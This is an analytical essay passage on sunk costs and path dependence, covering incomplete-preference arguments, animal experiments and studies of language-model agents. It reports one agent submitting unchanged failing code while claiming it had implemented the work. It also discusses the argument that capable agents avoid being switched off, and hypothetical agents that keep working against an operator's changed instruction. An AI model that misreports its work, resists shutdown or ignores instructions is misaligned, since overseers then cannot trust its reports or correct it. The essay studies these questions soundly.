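Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract under which each of them sometimes gives up his veto, at random. They set the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as they would without the contract. Suppose that without it they would get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. If the contract moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, they get mushroom 20% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 50%. John's expected utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2, and David's from 2.0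 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with this pattern are unstable, and that only preferences that a utility function can describe are stable.

The argument is informal and has several acknowledged gaps. John and David have to agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find a contract that suits them both. They also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless someone else designed them that way.

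Petersen replies that John and David miss the gains because they refuse every swap that they don't both prefer, not because of incomplete preferences. An agent that plans ahead could accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni without deciding that anchovy is better than mushroom. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he proves that an agent that follows his rule never ends up with a plan that was worse than another one available at the start, provided that no strict preference forms part of a cycle. The result also holds when chance events intervene, if the agent predicts its own later choices. This is a strong answer for a single agent, but two friends would still have to trust each other to carry out the plan, and they might need a contract for that.

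Petersen thinks the rule needn't gradually make the agent act as though its preferences were complete. If it did, its success would mean little. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five meters away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we haven't learned that it prefers hay. If the agent later meets options it had never considered, its past choices may start to settle comparisons that were open before. Petersen proves a limit to this, which depends on how many options the agent can't compare with one another.

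A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", meaning that the agent gives up its freedom at the start instead of bit by bit. If we watch only one mule on one walk, the objection is fair, because a mule that preferred hay would take the same path. But we could tell the two apart by adding a little water to the bucket before they set off. The extra water would decide the choice for a mule that had been exactly indifferent, while a mule that couldn't compare hay and water might still go either way. This difference matters to Thornley, who hopes to use such gaps in preferences to design AI systems that willingly shut down.

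## Sunk-cost behavior in animals

Biologists call honoring sunk costs the "Concorde fallacy", and they first criticized it in each other's theories. In 1972, Robert Trivers argued that female animals are usually more committed to their young than males are, partly because an egg takes more resources to make than a sperm, so a female has more to lose if the young die. Richard Dawkins and T. R. Carlisle objected in 1976 that the British government had reasoned the same way about Concorde, its unprofitable airliner. A mother can't recover what she put into the egg by staying, so her decision should depend on how many offspring she can expect to raise from now on if she stays and if she leaves.

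Whether animals themselves honor sunk costs is a separate question. If the habit reduces fitness, natural selection should tend to remove it. Animals are also useful for testing explanations of why people honor sunk costs. People may do so because they worry about looking wasteful or care how their life story turns out, but a pigeon presumably has neither concern.

### Wasps in a shared burrow

A female digger wasp stocks a burrow with paralyzed katydids, insects related to crickets, as food for her larvae. Occasionally two females stock the same burrow without realizing it. When they meet, they fight until one flees, and the winner keeps everything. In *Do Digger Wasps Commit the Concorde Fallacy?*, Dawkins and Brockmann (1980) measured each wasp's investment by the number of katydids she had brought. Dawkins reports in a later book, quoted by the free-market think tank FEE, that each wasp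 seemed to fight for a time proportional to her own catch rather than to the total in the burrow.

*Reply from R.M. Coleman and M.R. Gross* (1992) gives an example in which two wasps fight over a burrow containing five katydids, two supplied by wasp A and three by wasp B. Wasp A is more likely to give up, although Dawkins and Brockmann had expected both wasps to fight equally hard because the burrow is worth five katydids to whichever wins it.

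Dawkins later suggested that a wasp may not be able to tell how many katydids a burrow contains. If so, her own catch is evidence about the total. If a rival has caught 2.5 katydids on average, A should expect the burrow to hold 4.5 and B should expect 5.5, so it makes sense for B to fight longer. The forgetful publisher had the same kind of reason for finishing the more expensive book. But this doesn't fully justify the wasps' behavior. If each wasp fights in proportion to her own catch, B fights 50% longer than A, although B's estimate of the total is only 22% higher.

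### What a parent has left

Researchers often tested birds for the sunk-cost fallacy by changing the number of eggs in their nests. Coleman and Gross (1991), in *Parental Investment Theory*, describe a typical design. Some females start with two eggs and others with four. Halfway through incubation, the experimenter removes two eggs from each larger clutch, leaving every female with two, and then puts a dummy predator near the nest. If the females that started with four defend their eggs more fiercely, the experimenter concludes that they are committing the fallacy, because they have invested more in incubation but have the same number of eggs to protect.

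Coleman and Gross reject this conclusion because the two groups don't have the same future. Energy that a bird spends on one brood is no longer available for the next, so a female that has spent more can expect fewer young later. Suppose defending the nest saves one extra chick on average, but carries a 20% risk that she dies and loses all her later broods. A female that could expect six more chicks would lose an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 by defending, so she should hold back. One that could expect only four would lose 0.8, so she should fight. Sargent and Gross, in *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy*, likewise argue that if reproducing now reduces later reproduction, past investment and expected benefits are necessarily linked.

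The two groups are therefore in different world-states, and the fiercer defense can be forward-looking. The same argument may apply to the wasps, since catching a third katydid probably left B worse off in some way. Fagerström (1982), in *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy*, also discussed the claim that the wasps were committing the fallacy.

Coleman and Gross also say that the Concorde fallacy has no role in understanding parental investment. I think this goes too far. Their argument shows that the egg experiment can't detect the fallacy, but a bird could still respond to past effort more strongly than her reserves justify. Researchers could test this by feeding the females that started with four eggs until they had regained the reserves they had used. If they still defended more fiercely, their reserves couldn't be the reason. Some evidence also suggests that birds don't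 weigh their future prospects as carefully as the theory predicts. Weatherhead (1979), in *Do Savannah Sparrows Commit the Concorde Fallacy?*, found that sparrows' defense of their nests depended little on their chance of nesting again that season.

Coleman and Gross argue that the energy an animal has spent should affect its later choices, but a risk it has survived should not. A male fish that drives a predator away from his brood risks dying and losing all his future young. He should consider that risk before he attacks, but once the predator has gone, only the energy he used should affect how he treats the brood. Machina takes the opposite view, that a risk someone has borne can still matter.

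### Pigeons and monkeys that carry on

In 1999, Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton reviewed the evidence and argued that animals and young children don't commit the sunk-cost fallacy. They thought human adults commit it because they have learned a rule against waste and apply it too widely. Later experiments cast doubt on the claim about animals.

The review *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes a task that Navarro and Fantino gave pigeons. On half the trials, a pigeon got food after ten pecks at a key. On the others it needed 40, 80 or 160, and it couldn't tell in advance how many a trial would take. It could peck a second key at any time to start a new trial.

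In one experiment, a pigeon that had pecked ten times without getting food did best to give up and start a new trial. Finishing the current trial would take at least 30 more pecks, while starting again, and giving up whenever ten pecks didn't produce food, would take about 20 pecks per reward on average. Many pigeons carried on anyway, but they usually quit when a change in the lights signalled that the trial was not a short one. Their persistence therefore seems to come largely from not knowing when their prospects have become worse, which doesn't require them to care about the pecks they have already made.

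Monkeys behaved similarly in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* (Watzek and Brosnan, 2020). The monkeys used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. The time required varied between trials, and they could quit whenever they liked. To get the most food for the least work, a monkey should have tried for one second and quit if no food came. Both species often went on too long, and were more likely to finish a trial the longer they had already spent on it. A visual signal that more work lay ahead reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

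*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes another pigeon experiment, in which ignorance is less likely to explain the birds' choices. The pigeons had learned that a green light meant 30 pecks for food and a red light meant ten. After a pigeon had made, say, ten pecks at green, the experimenters let it choose between the remaining 20 and switching to red for ten. Pigeons generally stayed with green, although this took twice as many pecks. This is the best evidence from pigeons that an animal will give up something to finish what it has started. But to show that the pecks already made are the reason, we also have to rule out that pigeons stay just because they are already standing at that key.

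### Ten seconds to go

In the best-known animal experiments since then, Sweis and co-authors (2018) gave mice, rats and people versions of the same task. Mice and rats ran around a loop of four "restaurants", each serving a different flavor of food. At each one, the pitch of a tone signaled how long the animal would have to wait, from 1 to 30 seconds. People waited for short video clips while watching a download bar. All three species had limited time, so a long wait for one reward left less time for others.

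The task had two stages. In the offer zone, the animal could accept or skip the offer. The countdown began only when the animal entered the wait zone, where it could still quit at any moment and go on to the next restaurant.

*Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include some of the original researchers, explains the main comparison. An animal that accepts a 15-second wait for food and has waited 5 seconds has 10 seconds left. So does one that accepts a 25-second wait for the same food and has waited 15 seconds. If only the future matters, the two should be equally likely to quit. In all three species, animals that had waited longer were less likely to quit.

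Time spent in the offer zone had no such effect, although it used up the same limited supply of time. Sweis and co-authors took this as a sign that sunk costs affect an animal's choices only after it has committed. The lack of effect in the offer zone also makes it hard to attribute the result to animals generally running out of time.

### Who is still waiting?

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argue that an animal that never considers its past could produce the same results. They note that the animals sometimes quit while waiting, even though they knew how long the wait would be when they accepted the offer and learned nothing new during it. So how much they wanted the reward must have varied from one visit to the next, and probably from one second to the next.

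Suppose a rat is willing to wait 16 seconds on half of its visits and 28 seconds on the other half, perhaps because it is hungrier then. It accepts an offer if it is willing to wait longer than the delay, and quits if the time it is willing to wait falls below the time left. On half of all visits, an itch or a noise with 10 seconds left reduces the time it is willing to wait by 8 seconds.

1. The rat accepts a 15-second offer on both kinds of visit. After 5 seconds, it has 10 to go. If it started at 16 and the itch comes, its willingness drops to 8 and it quits. This happens on a quarter of the visits, so it stays on 75%.
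2. It accepts a 25-second offer only when it starts at 28. After 15 seconds, it again has 10 to go. The itch can only bring its willingness down to 20, so it stays on 100%.

The rat is more likely to stay after waiting longer, even though the time left is the same. It follows the same rule throughout and doesn't keep track of how long it has waited. The visits on which it had waited 15 seconds were the ones on which it wanted the food more. We saw the same kind of selection with the investor, who finishes more of her expensive projects because she starts an expensive project only if it is good.

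Ott and colleagues simulated an agent of this kind, whose willingness to wait varied between visits and drifted at random during each wait, and it reproduced the main pattern in the data. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* raises the same problem outside restaurant tasks because it compares lever presses already made with presses still to go. Ott and colleagues also apply their criticism to the joystick experiments with monkeys.

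They also propose a better experiment, in which researchers could replace the time left with a new, randomly chosen delay while an animal is waiting. The length of the original offer would no longer reveal how much time was left. In their simulations, this removed the apparent sunk cost effect for the forward-looking agent but not for one that really became more willing to wait with every second it had spent. The method assumes that a new offer makes the animal value the reward afresh. If its keenness carried over from the original offer, the animals still waiting late in a trial would still be unusually keen.

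### The reply

Redish and colleagues agree that the simulated agent shows the effect, but they deny that selection causes it. They changed the simulation so that the agent accepted every offer, which should weaken the link between long offers and high initial willingness. The effect didn't shrink and may have grown. They also varied the noise and found that the difference in initial willingness didn't predict the size of the effect.

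Redish and colleagues think that Ott and colleagues built sensitivity to sunk costs into their model in two ways. The agent's threshold for quitting falls by one second for every second it waits, and nothing stops its willingness to wait from drifting far above that threshold. When Redish and colleagues kept the threshold constant and prevented willingness from rising, the sensitivity to sunk costs disappeared.

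I don't find this part of the reply convincing. The threshold is the number of seconds left, so any two agents with 10 seconds to go have the same threshold, however long each has waited. An agent with a fixed threshold would ignore how close it was to the food. The drift in willingness can also produce its own selection effect, even if every visit starts the same way and the rat accepts every offer.

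Suppose the rat is always willing to wait 26 seconds at first. After 2 seconds, its willingness rises to 36 seconds or falls to 16, with equal chances. A 25-second offer then has 23 seconds to go, so the rat quits if its willingness fell. A 15-second offer has only 13 seconds to go, so the rat stays either way. When 10 seconds remain, its willingness falls by 10 seconds on half of the remaining visits. On the long offer, the rat was willing to wait 36 seconds on every remaining visit, so it still stays. On the short offer, it was willing to wait only 16 seconds on half of the visits, and it quits on half of those. Of the visits that reach this point, it therefore stays on 100% of those with long offers and 75% of those with short ones, as before.

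Accepting every offer doesn't remove the first kind of selection either. An agent that accepts a delay it isn't willing to wait for will usually quit almost at once. Redish and colleagues' baseline group, those that have waited 0 seconds, includes such agents and so looks less persistent.

Their other evidence is stronger. They estimated how noisy each mouse's and rat's choices were, then checked whether the model could reproduce both the animal's apparent sunk cost effect and the way its chance of finishing changed with the time left. In every group they tested, the model failed to reproduce at least one of these. So the simple model leaves something out, which could be a real sunk cost effect. But Ott and colleagues don't claim their model explains everything the animals did, and their criticism applies to any animal whose interest in the reward varies.

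Several other findings fit both accounts:

- The effect appears mainly when the time left is longer than the animal would usually accept. Redish and colleagues think the animal is reluctant to admit a mistake, but their own simulations of the rival model show the same pattern.
- Rats in a version without an offer zone showed no effect for the first few seconds. Redish and colleagues think they hadn't yet committed themselves. But they also rarely quit during those seconds, so there had been little selection.
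- The effect disappeared when people had to watch for a subtle change in the color of a button, an experiment that *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* reports. Ott and colleagues point out that distracted people rarely quit, even after accepting poor offers, which again leaves little room for selection.

The waiting tasks therefore don't yet show whether mice, rats or people take into account the time they have already spent. The experiment with random new delays would be a much better test.

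### Foods met when hungry

The evidence is clearer that an animal's past can affect its choices through what it has learned. Marsh and co-authors trained starlings on two equally good food sources, one when the birds were hungry and the other after they had eaten. When the birds later had to choose, they preferred the source they had met when hungry, whether or not they were hungry at the time. Pompilio and co-authors (2006) found the same preference in locusts, so it doesn't require a large brain.

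Suppose the benefit of having energy reserves r is √r, which rises more slowly as reserves grow. A bird eats 5 units of one food when it is hungry, which takes its reserves from 4 to 9, a benefit of 3 − 2 = 1. It eats 5 units of another food when it is well fed, which takes its reserves from 16 to 21, a benefit of about 0.58. If the bird remembers how much each food benefited it, rather than the size of the meal, it will later choose the first food, even when its reserves are 9 and a meal of either food would add the same benefit, about 0.74.

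If we swapped which food the bird met when hungry, it would choose the other one, even though its body and the foods would be the same. The choice is therefore path dependent if we ignore memories that don't affect how good the outcomes are. The bird is using an old measurement as if it still applied, rather than valuing the past for its own sake, and this can lead it to choose a worse option. Pompilio and Kacelnik found that starlings sometimes preferred a food that took longer to arrive if they had learned about it when they were hungrier.

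This kind of learning can also make effort attractive. An animal that works hard for food uses up energy, so the food does it more good, and the animal may remember that source as better. Redish and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because people don't become hungry for videos and time in the offer zone made no difference. They think similar problems affect a related theory, in which a reward seems better by contrast with the unpleasant state before it.

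### Why a cheap rule can win

Selection can favor these habits even if they aren't the best possible response to every situation. Coleman and Gross note that the machinery an animal needs to count its young or judge its food supply has drawbacks of its own. Suppose keeping track of its chances would save a bird 10 seconds on one meal in 20 but take an extra second of attention at every meal. The bird would save an average of half a second per meal but lose a full second, so it would do better to just finish what it starts, even though it would sometimes carry on too long.

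Past effort is a useful cue partly because it often relates to what comes next. A parent that has put a lot of effort into one brood usually has less left for later ones, and an animal that has worked for a while is usually closer to food. Navarro and Fantino's task is unusual because ten unrewarded pecks are a sign that the food is further away than it seemed. An animal may also learn to persist. *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Fujimaki and Sakagami, 2016) describes a preliminary test in which pigeons came to honor sunk costs after learning that more work brought more food.

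Redish and colleagues suggest that a reluctance to waste past effort could help an animal or person get through the hardest part of a long task, when the remaining effort seems too great, and they compare this to a runner near the end of a marathon. The same reluctance may also lead animals to spend more time deciding before they commit. With experience, mice and rats spent longer in the offer zone, although they could have considered the offer in the wait zone while the countdown ran. One possible reason is that they found it hard to quit once they had entered the wait zone. If so, they behaved a little like the sophisticated agent who pays in advance because she knows what she will do later.

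A similar argument may explain why some animals are reluctant to trade. In *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos (2008) identified fruit and cereal treats that a monkey liked equally. Once the monkey owned one, it wanted far more than an equally good treat in exchange, and the researchers ruled out the trouble and delay of trading as explanations. Brosnan and co-authors had earlier reported an endowment effect in chimpanzees, for food but not for toys. In the wild, an animal that lets go of its food before it has something else will often end up with neither. It is therefore sensible to hold on, and a monkey may keep doing so even with an experimenter who always completes the trade.

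## Path dependence in trained AI agents

Researchers can change an AI agent's past and leave nearly everything else about it the same, which they can't do with a monkey. Most current agents are language models, programs trained to continue text, that run in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search. A computer carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next action. That text is often the agent's only record of the task so far, so an experimenter can insert ten searches that the agent never made, then run the same model from the same point hundreds of times.

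To test whether the agent's choices are path dependent, we change the record and keep the files, the options and the remaining budget the same. The new record must also contain the same information about the task, which is the hardest condition to meet because changing the record usually changes the information in it.

### How the past gets into a choice

One way a trained agent's past can affect its choices is through stored values. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, and some agents trained this way store an estimate of each action's value. Suppose a delivery robot learned its routes while builders were blocking a corridor, and it estimates 10 minutes for the corridor and 6 for a ramp. The builders have since left, and the corridor now takes 4 minutes. If each trip moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest time, the corridor estimate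 after n trips along it is 4 + 6 × 0.9ⁿ. The robot would need 11 of these trips before the estimate fell below 6 minutes, but it may never make them because it keeps taking the ramp.

A second robot, which learned its routes after the builders left, takes the corridor. If the first robot has no information about the change, it is merely misinformed. But if both robots have a map with the correct times and the first still uses its stored estimate, its choice is path dependent, like that of the starlings that preferred a food they had encountered when hungry.

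The past can also be evidence about something the agent can't see. An agent that gives up on a web service after several failed requests may be forward-looking, like someone who stops rolling a die that may have no six. If so, it should also give up when it finds the same failures in another agent's log.

Imitation is a third route to path dependence. Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, including stories about managers who won't abandon a failing project and textbooks that call this a fallacy. The prompt can make either kind of continuation more likely. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much a prompt can matter, using a classic conformity experiment in which several people give an obviously wrong answer before the participant speaks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described an ordinary task,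 but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. If a model finishes a project because a person in such a story would, but would drop it if the story mentioned no earlier spending, its choice is path dependent, whether or not the model cares about waste.

Finally, a model reads its own earlier output. Once it has written that a bug is in the payment code, it will probably keep looking there, since text usually stays consistent with what came before. If the agent wrote that sentence because of something it found, continuing to look there is a response to evidence. But if the sentence was an arbitrary guess, and a different guess would have sent the agent elsewhere, the later choice is path dependent. Path dependence can be useful because it helps an agent stick to a plan.

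Repetition alone doesn't show that a model is following its earlier output. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 played an online game in which each potion has one fixed recipe. It tended to choose the same potion and ingredients again, even when that combination had failed and so could never work. But a model with a fixed preference for one option would also repeat itself. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text version of the game with the randomness in its answers set to zero, its favorite potion was the first on the list in every run.

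### Investments on paper

The simplest way to look for a sunk cost effect is to describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted Staw's investment experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini and ran it 6,500 times across four versions.

In the first version, the model put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions, read that division's results for the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. After bad results, it gave the division it had chosen $4.65 million on average. When it read that a predecessor had made the first choice, it gave that division $5.18 million. This small effect is the opposite of what Staw found in his experiment, where people invested most when they were responsible for a failure. However, only the model that had made the first choice read that its job depended on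 sound judgment, which is a forward-looking reason to be careful.

In the second version, the model advised a vice president who wanted to put more money into the division he had chosen before. It supported him in none of 500 trials after bad results and in only 5.6% of trials after good results. The model seems to have disliked the plan for some other reason, so its refusals after bad results don't show that it rejects sunk costs as a reason to invest.

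The other two versions produced the opposite result. When two copies of the model discussed a failing investment as equals, they kept funding it in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy made the decision and the other only advised. However, the published figures are inconsistent. The average shares given to one division are 0.462 and 0.992 in two groups of almost equal size, which would make the overall average about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487. Every trial also followed a failure that the agents were responsible for, so the trials don't show what the agents would have done with a different history.

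In the last version, the model played a finance executive who had championed a division for over twenty years. The division was declining, he was going through a divorce, and his stock options were tied to the division. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. Barkett and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of escalation, but someone who holds stock options in a division has a selfish, forward-looking reason to fund it. To test for a sunk cost effect, the researchers would need to run the same scenario with an executive who had just arrived but had the same options, divorce and job worries.

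Bose varied the history by including or leaving out a sentence about earlier investment. The experiment covered twelve conditions, with about 160 answers from gpt-oss-120B in each. Some prompts named the sunk cost experiment and others didn't, some used a familiar story and others an invented one, and some gave the model an agreeable or a skeptical personality. The sentence about investment made no difference in nine conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points of difference in the other three. Bose takes the effect in people to be about 35 points.

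This is good evidence that mentioning past spending doesn't automatically make the model continue. But the model was also told that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. This nearly gave away the answer, so the test could easily have missed a weak tendency to honor sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer's TV dinner experiment, where the options were equally good, would be a more sensitive test.

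### Ten searches down the wrong trail

Agents seem more likely to stick with their earlier choices when they have to act than when they only say what they would do. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions about invented people and organizations, and a small collection of documents to search. One question asks which organization the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. Four documents lead from the event to the curator and then to the answer. Others lead through the organizing committee to a different, irrelevant organization.

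Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu inserted ten searches into its record. In one condition, these searches followed the dead end. In another, they were about unrelated people and organizations, but the record had the same structure and almost the same length. In every condition, the agent could then search or open documents a total of 12 times. Xiao and Yu counted the agent as switching if at least one of its searches returned mainly documents from the useful trail.

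All nine models in this test always switched when no record was inserted. After the unrelated searches, eight still always switched, and Qwen3-Next switched 87% of the time. After the dead-end searches, Qwen3-Next switched 23.5% of the time, seven other models switched between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points less often than after the unrelated searches, and MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected. The length of the record therefore can't explain most of the effect.

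However, the two records don't contain the same information. The dead-end record is full of names connected with the event, and an agent may reasonably think that one more search will link them to the answer. The agent would be wrong about what that search will find, which is different from wanting to make use of past work.

Xiao and Yu also gave agents the same summary of earlier steps, described either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. None of the ten models showed a reliable difference. If anything, Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often after someone else's work than after its own, though this result didn't pass their statistical test. So these agents don't seem especially attached to their own efforts. They might still give weight to effort regardless of who made it, as people sometimes do with a partner's work. Researchers could test this by giving agents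 the same findings and varying only whether it took two searches or ten to get them.

In another experiment, agents made their own first five searches, and the researchers arranged the results to lead toward the dead end. Qwen3-Next reached a search with normal results in only 25 of 200 runs, but it switched in 24 of those. We can't conclude that making its own searches made it switch, because the other 175 runs had already stopped. As with the rats still waiting for food, the runs that lasted that long may have been unusual.

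The order of the evidence had a much larger effect. Nine of ten models gave the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points, when a document supporting it appeared above one supporting the right answer instead of below it. The agents could search or open documents only three times in total, so the order affected what they read. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 runs where the document supporting it came first but the model opened the one supporting the right answer. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in about two-thirds of such runs, so missing information can't fully explain the effect in that model.

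### A half-full net

Molinaro and colleagues also tested models on a fishing game designed to study why people stick with a goal too long. In each of 300 rounds, a player sees offers of crab, octopus and fish and takes one. A net holds only one kind of animal, so switching to another kind empties it. The player scores a point for each full net.

Suppose a net holds 33 and contains 15 crabs, and every remaining round offers 2 crabs or 6 octopuses. Filling the net with crabs would take nine more rounds, while emptying it and starting on octopuses would take six, so the player should switch. With 25 crabs in the net, the player should keep collecting crabs, since only four more rounds are needed. Past effort matters here because the crabs already in the net reduce the number of rounds needed to fill it.

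The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to carry on. The best possible player would score 0:

| Player | Advantage needed before switching | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

GPT-5 persisted longer than people and filled fewer nets. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, switched too readily and did worst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it never switched animals in 30 of its 40 runs and switched only once in each of the other 10.

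These models clearly make mistakes that hurt their results, but the mistakes may not depend on the past. A model that overestimates the value of a half-full net, or expects poor offers to improve soon, would persist just as long with a net that someone else had filled. Researchers could check this by starting some games with animals already in the net. If a model was quicker to give up a net it started with than an identical one it had filled itself, its choice would be path dependent.

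### Somebody else's code

Programming agents often take over work that another agent has started. In Li, Liu and colleagues' *SWE-Residual* (2026), five agents received 198 pieces of work that an earlier agent had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. They saw the original request and the changed files but were not told that the earlier attempt had failed. On programming tasks, their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from scratch. GLM-5.3-Flash had the largest drop, from 68.9% to 15.4%.

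When these agents failed, they usually left the work much as they had found it. Depending on the agent, 59% to 88% of failed attempts ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start, although the agents passed most of those tests when they began from scratch. In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash looked over the files, ran the visible tests and submitted the work unchanged, but wrote "I have implemented the requested encryption package" in its closing message.

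Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the agents let the existing code define what remained to be done. Agents that started from scratch had different files, so this isn't path dependence. The inherited code was also usually worth keeping, since the typical example already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Still, the agents could always have discarded the changes and started again, and none did. Their mistake was to treat finished-looking code as better evidence than it was. GPT-6-Sol did this less often. In 11 of 30 failed attempts the researchers examined, it identified the fault and tried to fix it.

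### Selling for less than you would pay

Some language models seem to show a reversed endowment effect, setting lower prices to sell an object than to buy it. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in the small model Qwen3-4B when they let it write out its reasoning before setting prices. Other models that reason before answering showed similar patterns. The researchers suggest that training to be helpful makes models name fair prices instead of bargaining hard.

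If the model traded at those prices, a trader could buy an object from it cheaply and sell it back for more, as with the collector who gave losses too little weight. But the model stated its prices in answer to separate questions, and it might refuse to buy the object back if it could see a record of the first sale.

Tak and colleagues also found little sign of loss aversion. Offered an even chance of winning one sum or losing another, Qwen3-4B mostly followed the average payoff, which agrees with Marks and Vollberg's results. But when prompted to act as if it were afraid, the model turned down every gamble. A model's attitude to losses may therefore reflect the role it has been given more than any lasting preference.

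### Why scenarios and tasks may disagree

In the written scenarios, single models mostly ignored past investments, while agents working on tasks often continued too long. These results come from different models, so part of the disagreement may be due to the models rather than the type of test. Nobody has yet tested the same model on both a scenario and a matching task with the same amount already spent.

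There are still good reasons to expect models to behave differently in scenarios and in tasks. A scenario gathers the relevant facts and asks for a decision, and a model that has read many explanations of the sunk cost fallacy can recognize the question. In a task, the agent has to realize for itself that there is a decision to make. The searching agents had to notice that their approach was failing and think of another, and the programming agents had to suspect that work that looked finished was not. An agent that never considers quitting will look as if it honors sunk costs, just as pigeons kept pecking until a change in the lights signaled that the odds were worse.

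Reasoning may matter too. Tak and colleagues found that models followed the axioms of rational choice more consistently when they could reason before answering, but Molinaro's team ran GPT-5 with as little reasoning as possible in its main game. A model may respond correctly to a scenario about sunk costs and still fail to ignore them halfway through a long task, so a good answer is weak evidence of how an agent will act during such a task.

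### From capable to forward-looking

People have tried to predict the behavior of much more capable systems from theory instead. The argument that Shah criticizes has these steps, once its assumption about world-states is made explicit:

1. A very capable agent won't keep losing, by its own standards, in ways it could foresee.
2. An agent that avoids such losses chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility.
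3. Its utility depends only on future world-states.
4. So whatever has happened before, it will work toward the states it values most. It will usually try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because an agent with a history utility, such as one that values keeping its word, need not lose anything by its own standards. The second step is also doubtful, since an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losses by remembering what it has turned down.

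Training might also support the third step, because developers mostly reward agents for results, such as code that passes its tests. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can see the whole state, then some strategy that ignores the past does at least as well as any other. An agent therefore doesn't need to consider the past to do well, but training won't necessarily stop it from doing so. Using the past only to choose between equally good actions doesn't lower the reward. If a habit of honoring sunk costs affects one training task in 200 and lowers the reward there by 2%, the average loss is 0.01%, and training could easily fail to remove the habit. In most real tasks, agents also can't see the whole state, so training rewards them for using their records, and they may learn to respond to irrelevant parts of those records too.

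### Four agents in one office

It is easier to see what depends on the third step if we compare agents that differ only in how they treat the past. Suppose four AI agents each work for a company and have spent $900 building a software tool:

- The state maximizer cares only about the company's future profits.
- The promise-keeper also cares about profits, but treats breaking its word as a loss of $500. It has promised to follow its operator's instructions.
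- The status-quo keeper follows profits when it can compare two options, and otherwise sticks with what it has.
- The sunk-cost honorer cares about profits, but subtracts 20 cents for every dollar it has spent on something it gives up.

The agents face three separate situations. In the first, the plan fails because finishing the tool would cost $300 more and the tool will bring in only $200. The promise-keeper has promised the tool to a customer. In the second, another team offers to swap the agent's server, which cost $400, for one that would earn the company $50 more. In the third, the operator tells the agent to drop the tool for a job that would earn $100 more. The status-quo keeper can't compare the two servers or the two jobs, because each is better in some ways.

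| Agent | The plan fails | A trade is offered | The instruction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State maximizer | Stops | Swaps | Changes jobs |
| Promise-keeper | Finishes the tool | Swaps | Changes jobs |
| Status-quo keeper | Stops | Keeps its server | Carries on |
| Sunk-cost honorer | Finishes the tool | Keeps its server | Carries on |

No single situation distinguishes all four. The promise-keeper and the sunk-cost honorer both continue when the plan fails, but only the promise-keeper stops if the customer says the tool is no longer needed. The status-quo keeper and the sunk-cost honorer both refuse the trade, but the sunk-cost honorer would accept it if the server had been free.

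The state maximizer and the promise-keeper both obey the new instruction, but for different reasons. If the new job earned $100 less than the old one, the state maximizer would carry on with the tool unless it expected disobedience to do more than $100 of damage. The promise-keeper would still change jobs. An operator who had only given profitable instructions could not tell which agent she had.

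The sunk-cost honorer is hard to test because its behavior changes during a task. It would give up the tool for a job worth $100 more only if it had spent less than $500. A developer who tested new instructions only in the first few minutes would conclude that it was perfectly obedient. The status-quo keeper's response depends on what counts as the status quo. If its designers made the latest instruction the default, rather than the current job, it would change jobs when told to.

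Today's agents don't fit neatly into any of these types. The model o4-mini took money away from a failing division, but when it played an executive with a stake in one, it gave that division most of its budget. To predict what such a model will do, we need to know its role and record as well as its capabilities.

### Will agents tidy up their preferences?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in 2021 that incoherent agents face pressure to become more coherent, even if no theorem proves that capable systems must have goals. An agent with conflicting preferences gets less of what it wants than it could, so if it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to. A system that starts with a jumble of half-formed goals may therefore come to pursue goals more consistently. Developers and customers add to this pressure because they also have reasons to replace an agent that keeps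 undoing its work.

This argument is better than one that tries to derive goals from the theorems alone, and it probably applies to several of the mistakes described here. A delivery robot that takes a slow route because of an old estimate is failing by its own standards, and so is an agent that submits broken code it was trying to fix. Better agents should make fewer such mistakes.

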